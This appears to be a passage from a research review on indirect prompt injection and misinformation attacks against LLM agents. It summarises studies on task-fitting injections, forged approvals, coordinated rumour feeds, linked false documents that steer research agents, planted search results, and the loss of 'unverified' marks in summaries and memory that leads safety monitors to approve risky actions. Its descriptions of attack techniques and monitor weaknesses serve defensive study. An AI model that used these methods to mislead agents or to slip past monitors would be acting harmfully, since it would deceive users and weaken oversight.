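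### The impossibility argument

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without blocking some legitimate actions. Their formal version has four steps:

1. When the agent decides whether to act, it has some verified evidence and some unverified claims. Its decision can depend only on these.
2. There is a possible situation in which the action is appropriate, and another in which an attacker has produced the same unverified claims and the action is inappropriate. The verified evidence is the same in both.
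3. The agent can't tell the two situations apart, so it must act with the same probability, p, in each.
4. In the attack, it makes the mistake of acting with probability p. In the legitimate case, it makes the mistake of refusing with probability 1 − p.

The two error rates therefore always add up to 1:

P(act | attack) + P(refuse | legitimate) = p + (1 − p) = 1

When an agent has the same evidence in two situations that call for opposite decisions, its error rate must be 50% or more in at least one of them. If it always makes the same decision, it is wrong every time in one of the two. In the refund case, the agent reads the same email whether the department head has approved the payment or has never heard of it. It will pay the fraudster if it always pays, and deny a genuine claim if it always refuses.

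The proof is simple, but it shows only that if every available set of checks leaves at least one such pair of situations, no choice of checks can remove the trade-off. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it does not establish that such a pair exists in every deployment. They support the condition with an informal argument that attackers can invent an unlimited range of contexts, while each method of verification covers only some of them.

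This argument doesn't apply to claims the agent can verify through an outside source. If the agent can look up approvals in a database that only department heads can edit, it will find an entry for a genuine approval but not for an invented one, so its evidence differs between the two situations. The check must cover the claim in question, though. A cryptographic signature would prove who sent the email, but an employee can sign a false statement about the department head. The agent could also ask the department head directly, but it would lose some of the independence that made it useful.

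The theorem also doesn't establish how often the hard cases occur or which error is worse. Suppose 2 of every 100 indistinguishable emails approving refunds are fraudulent. A company could pay all 100 refunds and lose the money from two, or hold all 100 until someone checks them. Both policies are consistent with the theorem, and a company that pays large refunds may reasonably prefer to wait.

The proof applies to a human clerk as much as to a language model, since both would face the same choice given the same evidence. It therefore can't explain most of the errors in the email experiment. When the user asked for a summary and the sender didn't claim to have permission, LLaMA had all the information it needed to withhold a reply. It might avoid that error if it understood the user's request better, but better verification wouldn't help.

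### Overriding the task and working within it

Attackers can try to replace the user's task or work within it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared which injections succeeded against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and against GPT-5, using 80 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal from AgentDojo. GPT-5 wrote the injections and revised them after seeing how the target responded. The best version of this method succeeded about 45% of the time against Qwen3-4B and under 5% of the time against GPT-5.

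Hofer and his coauthors then read the successful injections and described two broad strategies. *Coercive* injections try to override the task, for instance by imitating a system alert or falsely marking the end of the preceding text. *Exploitative* injections work with the task. A generic override often succeeded against Qwen3-4B on the first attempt, while GPT-5 usually ignored such commands and continued with the user's request.

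The injections that succeeded against GPT-5 made the attacker's action look like ordinary document content or a necessary step. In one case, the user asked about a bill to which the attacker had added payment details. GPT-5 flagged the account number as odd and asked for confirmation, but still used the details. In another, the user wanted a calendar event, and the agent deleted a file after the injection presented this as a condition for using the calendar.

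This contrast is informative about GPT-5, but it doesn't show that Qwen3-4B is less vulnerable to task-fitting injections. The search stopped when it found an injection that worked, so it was unlikely to reach subtler ones on a model that obeyed crude commands. Hofer and colleagues also don't report how many successes each strategy produced. The calendar injection looked like a technical notice as well as a prerequisite, so its official form may have contributed to its success.

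Experiments that keep the attacker's goal the same give more direct evidence. *Decision Hijacking* (2026) tested injections against Jev, a system that assigns probabilities to possible decisions. Adding a command to ignore previous instructions, while leaving the rest of the input unchanged, lowered the probability of the attacker's chosen decision on average. Most cases changed very little, and a small group with large drops accounted for much of the average decrease.

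*Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) compares pairs of injections that request the same tool call. In one pair, the first injection declares the user's task finished and demands the call, while the second presents the call as a check that the task requires. With the second wording, the agent made the call and went on with the user's work. The paper notes that these selected examples don't show how often the strategy succeeds.

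Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, made a larger comparison. They built 90 cases in which the attacker tampers with a decision that the user's task already requires. In one, an agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item. The order record supports a refund of $899.99, and the buyer wants $1,074.99. The researchers kept the task, the attacker, the location of the text and the harmful outcome the same, and varied the reason that the buyer gives:

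| What the injection targets | The buyer's approach |
|---|---|
| The objective | Ask for the larger refund |
| The rule for deciding | Cite an invented policy that adds repair costs |
| The consequences | Warn that a smaller refund will trigger a payment dispute |
| The available actions | Claim that the system can't process a smaller amount |
| The meaning of a record | Claim that the displayed price leaves out a repair allowance |
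| The current state | State that the authorized total is the larger amount |

Across five models without a defense, false rules, false limits on the available actions and false statements about the current state each had a higher average success rate than stating the attacker's objective directly. False consequences and false readings of a record did not. An attacker can therefore often succeed more by misinforming the agent about the task than by asking for the result.

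All six approaches fit the task, so this comparison doesn't measure whether fitting the task makes a request more effective than an unrelated one. It does show that the reason given matters when the fit and the outcome stay the same. It also shows how little an attack needs to change, since the agent has to issue a refund anyway and the attacker alters only the amount.

### Near-target injection

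Most benchmarks test whether an agent will do something unrelated to its task, such as changing a password while it sets up a payment. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested *near-target* injections, which are meant to produce a result that closely resembles the correct one. In one banking task, the user wants a recurring payment of 50 to start on April 1. An injection meant to cause an incorrect result would change the start date to April 2, and one meant to cause a harmful result would change the amount to 51.

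More formally, they start from a correct outcome y_ref and define the near targets as

{y : d(y, y_ref) ≤ ε and y violates the task}

where d measures how different two outcomes are and ε sets how close they must be. In practice, they did not calculate this distance. They asked a language model to write similar but wrong outcomes, then had other models and people check that the outcomes really were wrong. As a separate check on closeness, they measured how likely a model considered each target compared with the correct answer. The median gap was 53–74% smaller for incorrect targets than for unrelated ones, and 45–61% smaller for harmful targets.

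The table gives their results on ten sets of language tasks, such as answering questions about a document that contains the injection. An attack counts as successful if at least one of three attempts works and the model didn't make the same error without the injection.

| Model | Unrelated target | Incorrect near target | Harmful near target |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% |
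| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% | 14.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |

Every model was more vulnerable to near targets than to unrelated ones. In the AgentDojo office tasks, attacks succeeded 1.5–5.9% of the time with unrelated targets, 7.5–32.4% with incorrect near targets and 2.8–12.8% with harmful ones. The agent comparison is less exact because a near-target attack usually counted as successful if the agent called the specified tool with the right arguments, while an unrelated attack had to change the environment.

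These results show that a model with a low attack success rate on unrelated targets may still be easy to mislead about the task itself. But the targets also differed in how much harm they would do, so the results don't show that fitting the task caused the higher rates. Starting a payment a day late is less serious than changing a password, and a model that resisted only dangerous actions would show the same pattern. The smaller increase for harmful near targets suggests that severity matters.

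Gong and colleagues also caution that their results don't show whether an attacker with a fixed goal would do better by disguising it as part of the task. The TRAP experiments by Korgul and colleagues come closer to answering that, because adding a reference to the user's request made attacks succeed more often while the attacker's goal stayed the same. Near targets may also be harder to write outside a benchmark. The model that wrote these injections had the user's request and a correct answer, while an outside attacker often has to guess both.

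### Would knowing the speaker be enough?

Ye and colleagues describe role confusion as a structural failure in which injected text gains the privileges of the speaker it resembles. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian see prompt injection in autonomous agents as increasingly a problem of judgment. The two accounts differ on what would happen if an agent always correctly identified who wrote each passage.

An agent that knew who wrote each piece of text would resist many of the attacks in this section. The most common strategy in the red-team loop was to forge a message from the user, which would fail if the agent knew that the outsider had written it. The 96.7% success rate is therefore partly evidence that identifying the author matters, although it comes from the work that presents the contextual account. The agent would need provenance for each part of the email, since a role tag applies the same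 label to the whole tool result.

Other failures would remain even if the agent knew who sent each request. The conference organizer was open about who they were, and the colleague with the out-of-scope request was the person the user had named. The agent that wrote to an outside contact could have known who had asked it to. In each case, the agent still had to work out what the sender was entitled to request.

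*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) falls between the two accounts. It treats indirect prompt injection as a confused deputy problem, a long-known security problem in which a program uses its own authority for someone who has none. On this view, an instruction to send $5,000 is valid if it comes from an authenticated user but a violation if it comes from an untrusted page. The rule works well for direct commands but gives less guidance to the clerk's agent, which must act on requests from people who have no right to command it.

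Zhang and colleagues narrow the question to whether a source has authority over the particular decision. In the dispute over the damaged item, the buyer can determine the answer to "What reason did the buyer give?" but not the size of the refund. The researchers classify a lie about the reason as misinformation instead of injection, because the agent consulted the right source. The agent would need independent evidence to detect the lie.

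Chang and colleagues argue that a trusted label doesn't authorize everything a source contains, since the source's authority can't exceed the user's task and the organization's policies. They describe a system that trusts all internal email, so a dishonest employee can send an instruction the system would distrust from an outsider.

Identifying the speaker is therefore necessary for many of these decisions but not sufficient. The accounts also predict different results for the paired emails, which researchers could test by applying role probes to LLaMA-3.3-70B. If role confusion causes the unauthorized replies, the emails that trigger them should score higher on Userness than the emails that don't. If the scores are equally low, the model has probably recognized that the text comes from someone other than the user but misjudged what that person is allowed to ask for.

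Authority can be hard for people to judge too. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators review 111 draft cases before settling on the final 90. The annotators agreed 92.8% of the time on whether the attacker controlled the text and 98.2% on whether accepting it would cause the specified harm. They agreed only 84.7% of the time on whether the user's request settled the decision or named a source that did, although the researchers had designed the requests to make this explicit.

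## Claims that support one another

The refund email can succeed without containing an instruction, as long as the agent accepts its claim that the refund was approved. A single email is weak evidence for that claim. But suppose the agent also finds a line in a shared spreadsheet that lists the refund as approved, and a calendar comment that mentions the approval. Agreement between sources is normally a good reason to believe something, but the same person wrote all three texts, so their agreement adds little support.

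The agent accepts the conclusion because these texts fit together, though it has no strong reason to trust any one of them. By contrast, agents believed the false records in a company database largely because of where the records came from.

### How one source can count as three

Suppose that before reading anything, the agent gives the approval a 10% chance of being real, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that each report is three times as likely to appear if the approval is real as if it isn't. Bayes' rule tells the agent to multiply its odds by this ratio for each independent report:

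1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27/9 = 3/1

Odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 75%. Reports are independent here if, once we know whether the approval is real, seeing one doesn't change the chance of seeing another. Reports from three colleagues who each spoke to the department head might roughly meet this condition.

If the second and third reports merely repeat the first, they add nothing, and the agent should multiply by 3 only once:

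1/9 × 3 × 1 × 1 = 3/9 = 1/3

That gives a probability of 25%. Coordinated text makes the agent use the first calculation when the second applies. Even 25% is too high if the author is a fraudster who would write the reports whether or not the approval exists. The first report is then equally likely in both cases, so the probability should stay at 10%.

Selection can do the same damage when every report is true. For example, 100 independent posts about a news event might each have a 30% chance of fitting a certain story if the story is true and a 10% chance if it is false. Someone who searches all 100 has a more than 99% chance of finding at least three that fit, whether or not the story is true. A reader who sees only three of those and treats them as a random sample will multiply the odds that the story is true by 27, even though the posts are almost no evidence for it.

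This arithmetic is a standard for judging an agent's conclusions, and a language model need not do the calculation. To meet the standard, the agent must know who wrote the reports and how the reports reached it, but the reports may not reveal either.

### True posts arranged into a false story

In *Lying with Truths*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether selected truths can lead models to an unsupported conclusion. They adapted PHEME, a collection of Twitter posts about rumors that spread during news events, into a dataset called CoPHEME. It covers six events, including the *Charlie Hebdo* attack, the siege of a Sydney café and the Germanwings crash. They drew the truths from posts that annotators had marked as true or as non-rumors. The conclusions to promote were 1,090 rumors marked as false or unverified.

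Three language-model agents prepared each feed. A "Writer" used the true posts to draft a story that made the rumor plausible. An "Editor" cut the draft into short posts and chose their order. A "Director" acted as the reader, rejected anything that contradicted the source material, and asked for revisions until the story seemed convincing. Separate simulated accounts then published the posts. The researchers call the method Generative Montage, after the film technique of placing shots side by side so that viewers infer a connection.

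In one feed, the posts placed the police officer Ahmed Merabet at the scene as the *Charlie Hebdo* attack began and later reported his death. A model concluded that he was the first victim, although no post gave the order of the deaths. In another feed, a count of 13 people appeared near reports about hostages, and the model concluded that there were 13 hostages.

Each of 14 models first described what a feed showed, without knowing the rumor, and then judged whether the feed supported the rumor. On average, the eight proprietary models accepted the rumor in 74.4% of runs and the six open-weight models in 70.3%. Rates for individual models ranged from 42.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 91.5% for Claude 3 Haiku.

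A later paper from the same group, *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), repeats these main figures, so it is not an independent replication. It adds experiments on why the models accept the stories.

Further review did little to correct the errors. When five copies of a model read the same feed and voted, the majority accepted the rumor in 59.6–75.0% of cases, depending on the group of models. A separate judge model that received the feed and all five reports accepted it in 57.7–69.5%. Five copies that read the same feed are much closer to one source than to five, so their agreement is weak evidence that the rumor is true.

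Several features of the test may make the models look more gullible than they are:

- Some of the rumors were unverified, so accepting one was unjustified but not necessarily wrong.
- The models had to answer true or false and could not say that the evidence was insufficient.
- The Writer could use vague wording, and another language model checked whether the posts were still accurate.
- Some stories came close to stating the rumor outright. The draft for the rumor that the Ottawa gunman had converted to Islam mentioned reports of a conversion.

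Models may also have remembered the events. GPT-4.1-mini recognized the event behind 44.5% of the rumors it saw without any feed.

Comparing ways of building the feed avoids some of these problems, because the rumors stay the same. On the *Charlie Hebdo* rumors, acceptance was 77.0% with the full method, 69.7% without the Editor's ordering, 63.5% without the Director's feedback and 26.8% when one model wrote everything from a single prompt. Ordering the posts therefore mattered, but most of the effect remained without it. The 50-point gap between the full method and the single prompt is harder to interpret, because the full method also used different prompts and many more model calls.

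More posts did not always help the attacker. With GPT-4.1-mini, acceptance peaked at 11–15 posts and fell at 16–20. Hu and colleagues suggest that longer feeds introduce contradictions, but the feeds differed in content as well as length.

### Does stronger reasoning make a model easier to mislead?

*Lying with Truths* claims that stronger reasoning makes models more susceptible. The evidence comes from small open-weight models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length, accepted 79.2% of the rumors, compared with 67.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. At 14 billion parameters, the rates were 76.8% and 71.9%. Asking a model to reason step by step also raised acceptance of the *Charlie Hebdo* rumors, from 67.8% to 70.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and, according to the later paper, from 74.9% to 81.7% for the 7B reasoning model.

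The proprietary models showed the opposite pattern. Acceptance fell from 85.5% for GPT-4.1-nano to 72.7% for GPT-4.1-mini and 65.9% for GPT-4.1. Across three generations of Claude Haiku, it fell from 91.5% to 76.7% and then 42.4%. Hu and colleagues attribute the reversal to the safety measures in proprietary models, but they didn't test this explanation.

The general claim is therefore too strong. Reasoning made some small models more likely to accept these stories, while more capable proprietary models resisted them better. That difference doesn't show that reasoning protects a model, because the proprietary models also differed in size and training. A better test would vary how long one model reasons and include stories whose conclusions the posts do establish. If longer reasoning made the model accept both kinds of story more often, it would have become more willing to draw conclusions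 in general, which is a different fault from becoming easier to deceive.

### What a single post contributes

The later paper measured how much each post moves a model toward the rumor. Let m(X) be the natural logarithm of the odds that a model answers "true" after reading X. The pull of post *i* is

δ_i = m(p_i) − m(∅)

or the change in these log-odds when the model reads that post alone instead of an empty feed. In the refund example, each independent report would have a pull of ln 3, or about 1.1.

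Hu and colleagues took 223 feeds that had already misled a reference model. For each of six open-weight models, they deleted the most influential post and, separately, a random other post. Deleting the most influential post lowered the log-odds by an average of 2.73 more than deleting the random one, although the difference ranged from 0.08 to 7.71 across models. It changed a "true" verdict in 15.5% of all the feeds, against 4.8% for random deletion. Since the models had initially accepted about 60% of the feeds, they still accepted most of those stories without the most influential post.

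Inserting the strongest posts into ordinary news feeds had almost no average effect on belief (+0.08, 95% confidence interval −0.04 to +0.20). This fits the idea that a post gains its influence from the surrounding story. But the ordinary feeds covered 251 rumors and the attack feeds only 37, so many of the inserted posts probably came from a story about a different claim, which would also explain the small effect.

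The researchers then built artificial worlds in which they could check exactly what a set of posts established. Some of the stories they wrote about these worlds supported their conclusions, and three models accepted those conclusions in more than 96% of readings. The influence of individual posts varied about as much in these stories as in the misleading ones, or more, so a monitor can't use this variation to detect a misleading story. Combining fragments into a conclusion is useful, and the models went wrong only when the conclusion needed a connection that the posts didn't establish.

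### Linked documents in research agents

Each post in the feeds was accurate, but an attacker willing to lie can give every document its own argument and have the documents cite one another. *FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on deep research agents, which divide a question into subtasks, search for material on each and write a long report.

In their example, a user asks about the state of commercial nuclear fusion. The attacker wants the agent to report that the mainstream magnetic approach has failed and that a fringe method, sonofusion, is taking over. Each false document starts from an uncontroversial premise and argues for one step of this story, and later documents use the conclusions of earlier ones as premises. The agent may then add a subtask on sonofusion, and its search for that subtask is likely to return more of the attacker's documents.

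To measure the damage, the researchers extracted 30 claims from each report and had another model check which ones matched claims in the false documents. Their score, PRISM, is

PRISM = Σ infected(c) · w(c) / Σ w(c)

where infected(c) is 1 if claim c matches and 0 if it doesn't, and w(c) is a weight from 4 for plain factual claims to 8 for claims that frame the whole topic. The weights are the researchers' own choice, and they did not calibrate them against the effect on readers.

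With five false documents competing against real web pages, the average score over 25 questions was 26.4%. It was highest for questions about future trends (35.1%) and lowest for comparisons of methods (14.2%), where the structure of the report leaves less room for a story. Pan and colleagues then separated the parts of the attack on ten of the questions, always using five documents:

| False documents | PRISM | Factual claims | Causal claims | Framing claims |
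|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare assertions | 20.6% | 21.2% | 17.8% | 33.7% |
| Each with its own reasoning | 27.9% | 37.8% | 29.9% | 28.4% |
| With reasoning and links to one another | 38.5% | 37.7% | 44.5% | 49.5% |

Adding reasoning raised the success rate for factual and causal claims. Linking the documents then raised the rate by 15 percentage points for causal claims and 21 for framing claims, but did not change it for factual claims. The links seem to have affected how the report explained and presented the subject more than which facts it contained. Agreement also appears to have been more effective than signs of authority, since AuthChain, an earlier attack that relies on such signs, scored 18.8% on the same questions.

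Ten questions are too few for precise estimates, and the scoring may overstate the attack's success. Documents that argue from uncontroversial premises contain statements that an honest report might also make, so some matches may be harmless. These matches could account for part of the gain from adding reasoning. The researchers report a score of 0% without an attack, which would rule this out if they compared those clean reports with the same false documents.

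A second experiment helps to explain how the story takes hold. Pan and colleagues saved the lists of subtasks from runs with one false document and with five, then reran each list with one or five false documents available:

| Subtask list taken from | One false document available | Five available |
|---|---|---|
| A run with one false document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| A run with five false documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

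With the first list, four extra documents made no difference because the agent rarely searched for what they contained. The second list raised the score even when only one false document was available. The false documents had shaped the agent's questions, which then led it to more of the same material. This later material looks to the agent like fresh confirmation, even though the agent's own search helped select it.

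If the false documents cause damage mainly through the agent's plan, keeping the plan tied to the user's question should reduce that damage. The researchers repeated the original question whenever the agent wrote subtasks or follow-up questions, and the score fell from 38.5% to 18.3%. The false documents could still enter the report through the original subtasks.

### How often search agents endorse planted pages

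Many agents answer from a single page of search results without such a long plan. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, measured how often these agents *endorse* a planted claim, meaning the final answer recommends what the attacker wants. They used 44 questions on health, finance, law and consumer technology. A program replaced one to three of the ten search results with the attacker's pages, so the attack always reached the agent's first search. The rates therefore measure how agents respond to planted pages and don't account for the difficulty of getting such pages into real search results.

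Across 13 models, the average endorsement rate was 13.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed the attacker's claim, GPT-5.4-mini did so in 0.8% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 31.4%. The method of attack made a large difference:

| What the attacker placed in the results | Average endorsement rate |
|---|---|
| A page with a hidden command | 0.3% |
| A search summary that differs from its page | 1.2% |
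| A page with a hidden false statement | 2.4% |
| One page that imitates an institution | 14.2% |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% |
| An apparent authority and two pages that cite it | 37.2% |

Comparing the two kinds of hidden text shows the difference between obeying and believing most directly. Both were in the same parts of the page, where a human visitor wouldn't see them. Gemini 3 Flash endorsed the attacker's product in 2.3% of cases when the message was written as a command, and in 18.2% when the same message was written as evidence.

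The lower rows are harder to compare because the last two methods used three pages and the imitation of an institution used one. Chen and colleagues therefore tested Gemini 3 Flash with different numbers of pages. Repeating the same institutional page two or three times made little difference. Adding different pages that agreed with one another raised the rate from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three. The pages' position in the results had no significant effect.

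The model gave exact copies little extra weight, as it should, so it evidently did more than count pages. But it seems to have treated differences in wording and type of site as signs of independence, and an attacker can easily produce both. The mistake is clearer with the pages that cited one another, which had the highest average rate even though their citations showed that they shared an origin. The apparent authority at the start of the chain may account for some of that rate.

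The attacker can also influence an answer without getting the agent to endorse the claim. In the citation-chain attack, a judge model classified 15.0% of the answers that did not endorse the claim as having still moved noticeably toward it.

The most resistant models may have low rates for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged the planted pages as possibly coordinated. GPT-5.4-mini searched less, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it relied more on its existing knowledge. A low starting probability gives some protection. An agent that starts at 1% instead of 10% should reach only about 21% after three independent reports like those in the refund example.

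In an extra test, the models had to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. Three planted pages praised an add-on that didn't exist. GPT-5.4-mini recommended installing it in all ten scenarios, perhaps because it had less information about such products. Claude never did. But when there was no attack, Claude wrongly denied in eight of ten scenarios that OpenClaw or a suitable add-on was legitimate, so some of its resistance in this test was general suspicion.

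### What evidence models find convincing

A 2024 study by Wan, Wallace and Klein, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, seems to count against the idea that models trust text for its style. The researchers gave models controversial questions and web pages supporting opposing answers. A page's relevance to the question mattered more than whether it looked scholarly. Scientific references and a neutral tone, which people tend to value, had little influence.

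A model could ignore a page's references and still mistake clipped working notes for its own thoughts. The role-probe experiments suggest that models infer who is speaking from style, but Wan and colleagues compared pages that all had the same role, as documents offered in evidence. Adding references makes such a page look more scholarly without making it sound like the user or the model's own reasoning.

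Their finding also implies an advantage for attackers who rely on coherence. Relevance is a kind of fit between a text and the task, and anyone who can guess the question can write a page that answers it directly. The planted search results were written to be relevant, and so was the refund email.

Wan and colleagues' finding is harder to reconcile with Kumar and Chopra's result that models often abandoned a correct answer when a note credited the wrong one to a "verified source". The results may differ because the note was the only evidence Kumar and Chopra's models had, whereas Wan and colleagues gave models pages with arguments on both sides. A model may rely on claims of authority when it has no content to compare. The note also explicitly described the source as verified, while a neutral tone is only an indirect sign of reliability.

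An experiment could test both kinds of style together by keeping a page's argument and relevance fixed while varying whether it looks scholarly and whether it reads like the model's own reasoning. If the two effects are separate, the scholarly style should barely change the answer or the role-probe scores, while the reasoning style should change both.

### Checking claims as well as commands

Defenses that look for commands will miss a page that only makes false statements. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) is named for attempts to control an agent with false, biased or misleading information instead of instructions. In one example, a website that sells airline tickets gives the agent no instructions but falsely promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. If the promise were true, an agent looking for the cheapest ticket would have good reason to buy there.

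Schlichtkrull argues that an agent can't detect such lies from the text alone, since false statements can look just like true ones. It has to do what a human fact-checker does, which he breaks into five steps: choose the claims worth checking, look for other evidence, judge the reliability of the sources, decide what to believe, and explain the decision to the user. The first step limits the work, because an agent can't investigate every sentence it reads.

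He tested 19 models on 60 invented scenarios involving topics such as charity, health and finance. In each, a model had found a misleading document and had to decide whether to include it in a summary for the user. He then repeated the test with a sentence refuting the document, a critical description of its source, or both. Averaging his results over the models gives these rates:

| Information supplied with the document | Misleading documents included |
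|---|---|
| None | 88% |
| A refutation | 39% |
| A warning about the source | 15% |
| Both | 5% |

The models could use good evidence when they had it, and a warning about who had written the document helped more than a refutation of its claims. But Schlichtkrull supplied this evidence himself, so the test doesn't show that an agent would find it. The scenarios also contained no honest documents, so a model could score well by rejecting everything. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, included only 3.3% of the documents after a refutation and none after a source warning, but these results don't show whether it could distinguish honest documents from dishonest ones.

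Schlichtkrull reports that the best automated fact-checking systems correctly judge 60–65% of real-world claims, and he warns that attackers can plant false material in the sources these systems consult. In the refund case, an agent that checks the email against the spreadsheet would find apparent confirmation, but from the same fraudster. Fact-checking helps only if whoever wrote the first source could not also have written the second.

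Checking statements one at a time would also miss a misleading story made of true posts, because each post would pass. Hu and colleagues tried to address this with a monitor that raises a warning when the posts promote a claim that no single post would establish. The warning, together with a new option to answer "uncertain", improved the accuracy of four models by 5.6–29.0 percentage points.

That gain is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that never accepted any claim would have scored 66.4%. The test set had 158 rumors and 80 true claims, and withholding judgment on a rumor counted as correct. With the monitor, the four models scored between 68.3% and 76.8% on feeds with fictional names, and lower on feeds with the real ones. The monitor also found no directly supporting post for 61% of the true claims, partly because it did not combine evidence from several posts. A more useful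 monitor would have to check whether the posts together establish the claim, including whether each connection comes from a source or from the agent's own inference.

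## What happens to trust when an agent summarizes or stores text

An agent on a long task can't keep everything it reads, so it condenses emails and tool results into summaries, saves short notes to memory, and passes notes to other agents. These steps can preserve the refund email's claim of approval but lose the signs that it came from a stranger.

Suppose the clerk's agent summarizes the inbox, stores the result, and leaves the payments to a second agent. The claim might change like this:

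| Step | Text at this step | What has disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | From an outside address: "The department head has approved this refund." | Nothing |
| Summary | The requester reports that the department head approved the refund. Not yet confirmed. | The sender's address and the tool tag |
| Memory | Department head approved the refund. | The requester and the doubt |
| Handoff | Pay the approved travel refund. | The department head, whom the second agent could have asked |

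Summarizing also changes the text's role. The email arrived as tool output, but the agent wrote the summary, so the claim can return later as the agent's own words. Forged reasoning has to imitate the model's style to pass as the model's own, but a summary doesn't have to because the model wrote it. The second agent then finds the approval in the system's own records, with no sign that it came from an unsupported sentence in a stranger's email.

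### Removing the "unverified" mark

*Silence Is Endorsement* calls this failure *verification-status laundering* and measures its effect on monitors, which are models that approve or refuse an agent's proposed action. The test used 40 risky actions, such as giving a contractor access to a dashboard, that would be legitimate only if someone had verified the authorization. Each monitor judged every action four times, each time with a different note. One note made no claim of authorization. The other three stated that the action was authorized, but one attributed the claim to a planning agent and marked it "unverified", one added nothing, and one marked the claim "verified".

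The table gives approval rates for seven of the eleven monitors.

| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | Bare claim | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2% | 88.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
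| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |

These monitors approved a bare claim about as often as a verified one. Losing the mark most affected the first four, which had treated it as a reason for caution. Qwen2.5-3B approved almost everything once a note mentioned authorization, even when the note also described the authorization as unverified.

Only part of the 89-point jump for Qwen2.5-14B comes from the false claim. This monitor approved 75.1% of the actions when there was no claim, and the bare claim raised approval by only 22 points. The rest of the jump comes from removing the mark, which had pushed approval far below 75.1%. A handoff that drops the mark therefore removes a warning and leaves a misleading claim.

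The bare note also lacked the attribution to the planning agent, so the jump doesn't measure the effect of one word. A separate test varied the wording, using a lower-precision copy of Qwen2.5-14B. Approval was 16% with "unverified", 87% when the text said only "requester-reported", and 98% with no mark at all. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 5%, 19% and 60%. Saying who made the claim was enough to keep Llama's approval rate low, but Qwen2.5-14B's rate stayed high unless the text said the claim was unchecked.

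### Where the mark disappears

The same study checked whether ordinary summarizing and storage remove the mark of doubt even without an attacker. Two stronger models labeled the outputs. Five models used as summarizers dropped the doubt entirely in 10–13% of 60 summaries, and the smallest model accounted for most of those losses. When five models compressed notes for memory, they dropped it in 36–90% of cases.

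Llama-3.1-8B preserved the doubt in all 12 of its summaries but lost it in 90% of its 50 memory notes. A memory note has to be short, so a model may cut "not yet confirmed" as an unnecessary detail.

In the full pipeline, one model summarized the marked claim, another compressed the summary for memory, and a monitor judged the result. Approval of risky actions rose from 5% with the mark intact to 81% after the pipeline for Llama-3.1-8B, from 4% to 67% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0% to 57% for Qwen2.5-14B. But with the mark intact, the same monitors also rejected 47–100% of safe requests, compared with none after the pipeline. Keeping the mark would therefore not by itself give a company a monitor that can tell safe requests from risky ones.

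A more faithful summarizer kept the wording of the doubt in 98% of outputs, up from 59%, but the rate of risky approvals fell by only about 10 points, to 43–48%. Its summaries often stated the authorization first and put the doubt in a separate sentence at the end. *Silence Is Endorsement* infers that the doubt has to stay attached to the claim. This is plausible, but the direct comparison of positions for the doubt used only four notes per monitor.

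Putting the status in a structured data field didn't reliably preserve it either. Llama-3.1-8B kept the doubt in every summary of prose input, but in only 10% of summaries of JSON input. Qwen2.5-7B kept it in 20–25% of cases with prose and 85–88% with JSON.

One possible fix, telling the monitor that authorization counts only if someone has verified it, had mixed results across six open-weight monitors. The instruction eliminated the effect of losing the mark for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B but increased it for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Llama-3.1-8B began to refuse many safe requests, even when their notes marked the authorization as verified.

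### Memories that hide their source

Most of those monitors were small or older models. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote pairs of conversation histories that contained the same claim from different sources. In one, the user says that they live in Seattle. In the other, an outside report says so, and the user never confirms it. If the agent stores "The user lives in Seattle" in both cases, it can't tell later whether it may update the user's profile. The report may well be true, but only the user's own statement authorizes the change.

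Let p be the claim and H the history it came from. The label ℓ*(p, H) records the authority of the claim's actual source, Π(ℓ*) is the set of uses that this authority permits, and Π̂(m) is the set of uses that the stored memory m implies. The memory has gained false authority if

Π̂(m) ⊄ Π(ℓ*(p, H))

which means that it implies at least one use the source doesn't permit.

The researchers combined the seven models with seven sets of instructions for writing memories, five of them adapted from existing memory systems. False authority appeared in 48 of the 49 combinations, and in the other, the model stored none of the unauthorized claims. On average, the models left out 74.0% of these claims, stored 17.8% with too much authority, and stored 8.2% with their limits intact. About two-thirds of the stored claims had gained authority.

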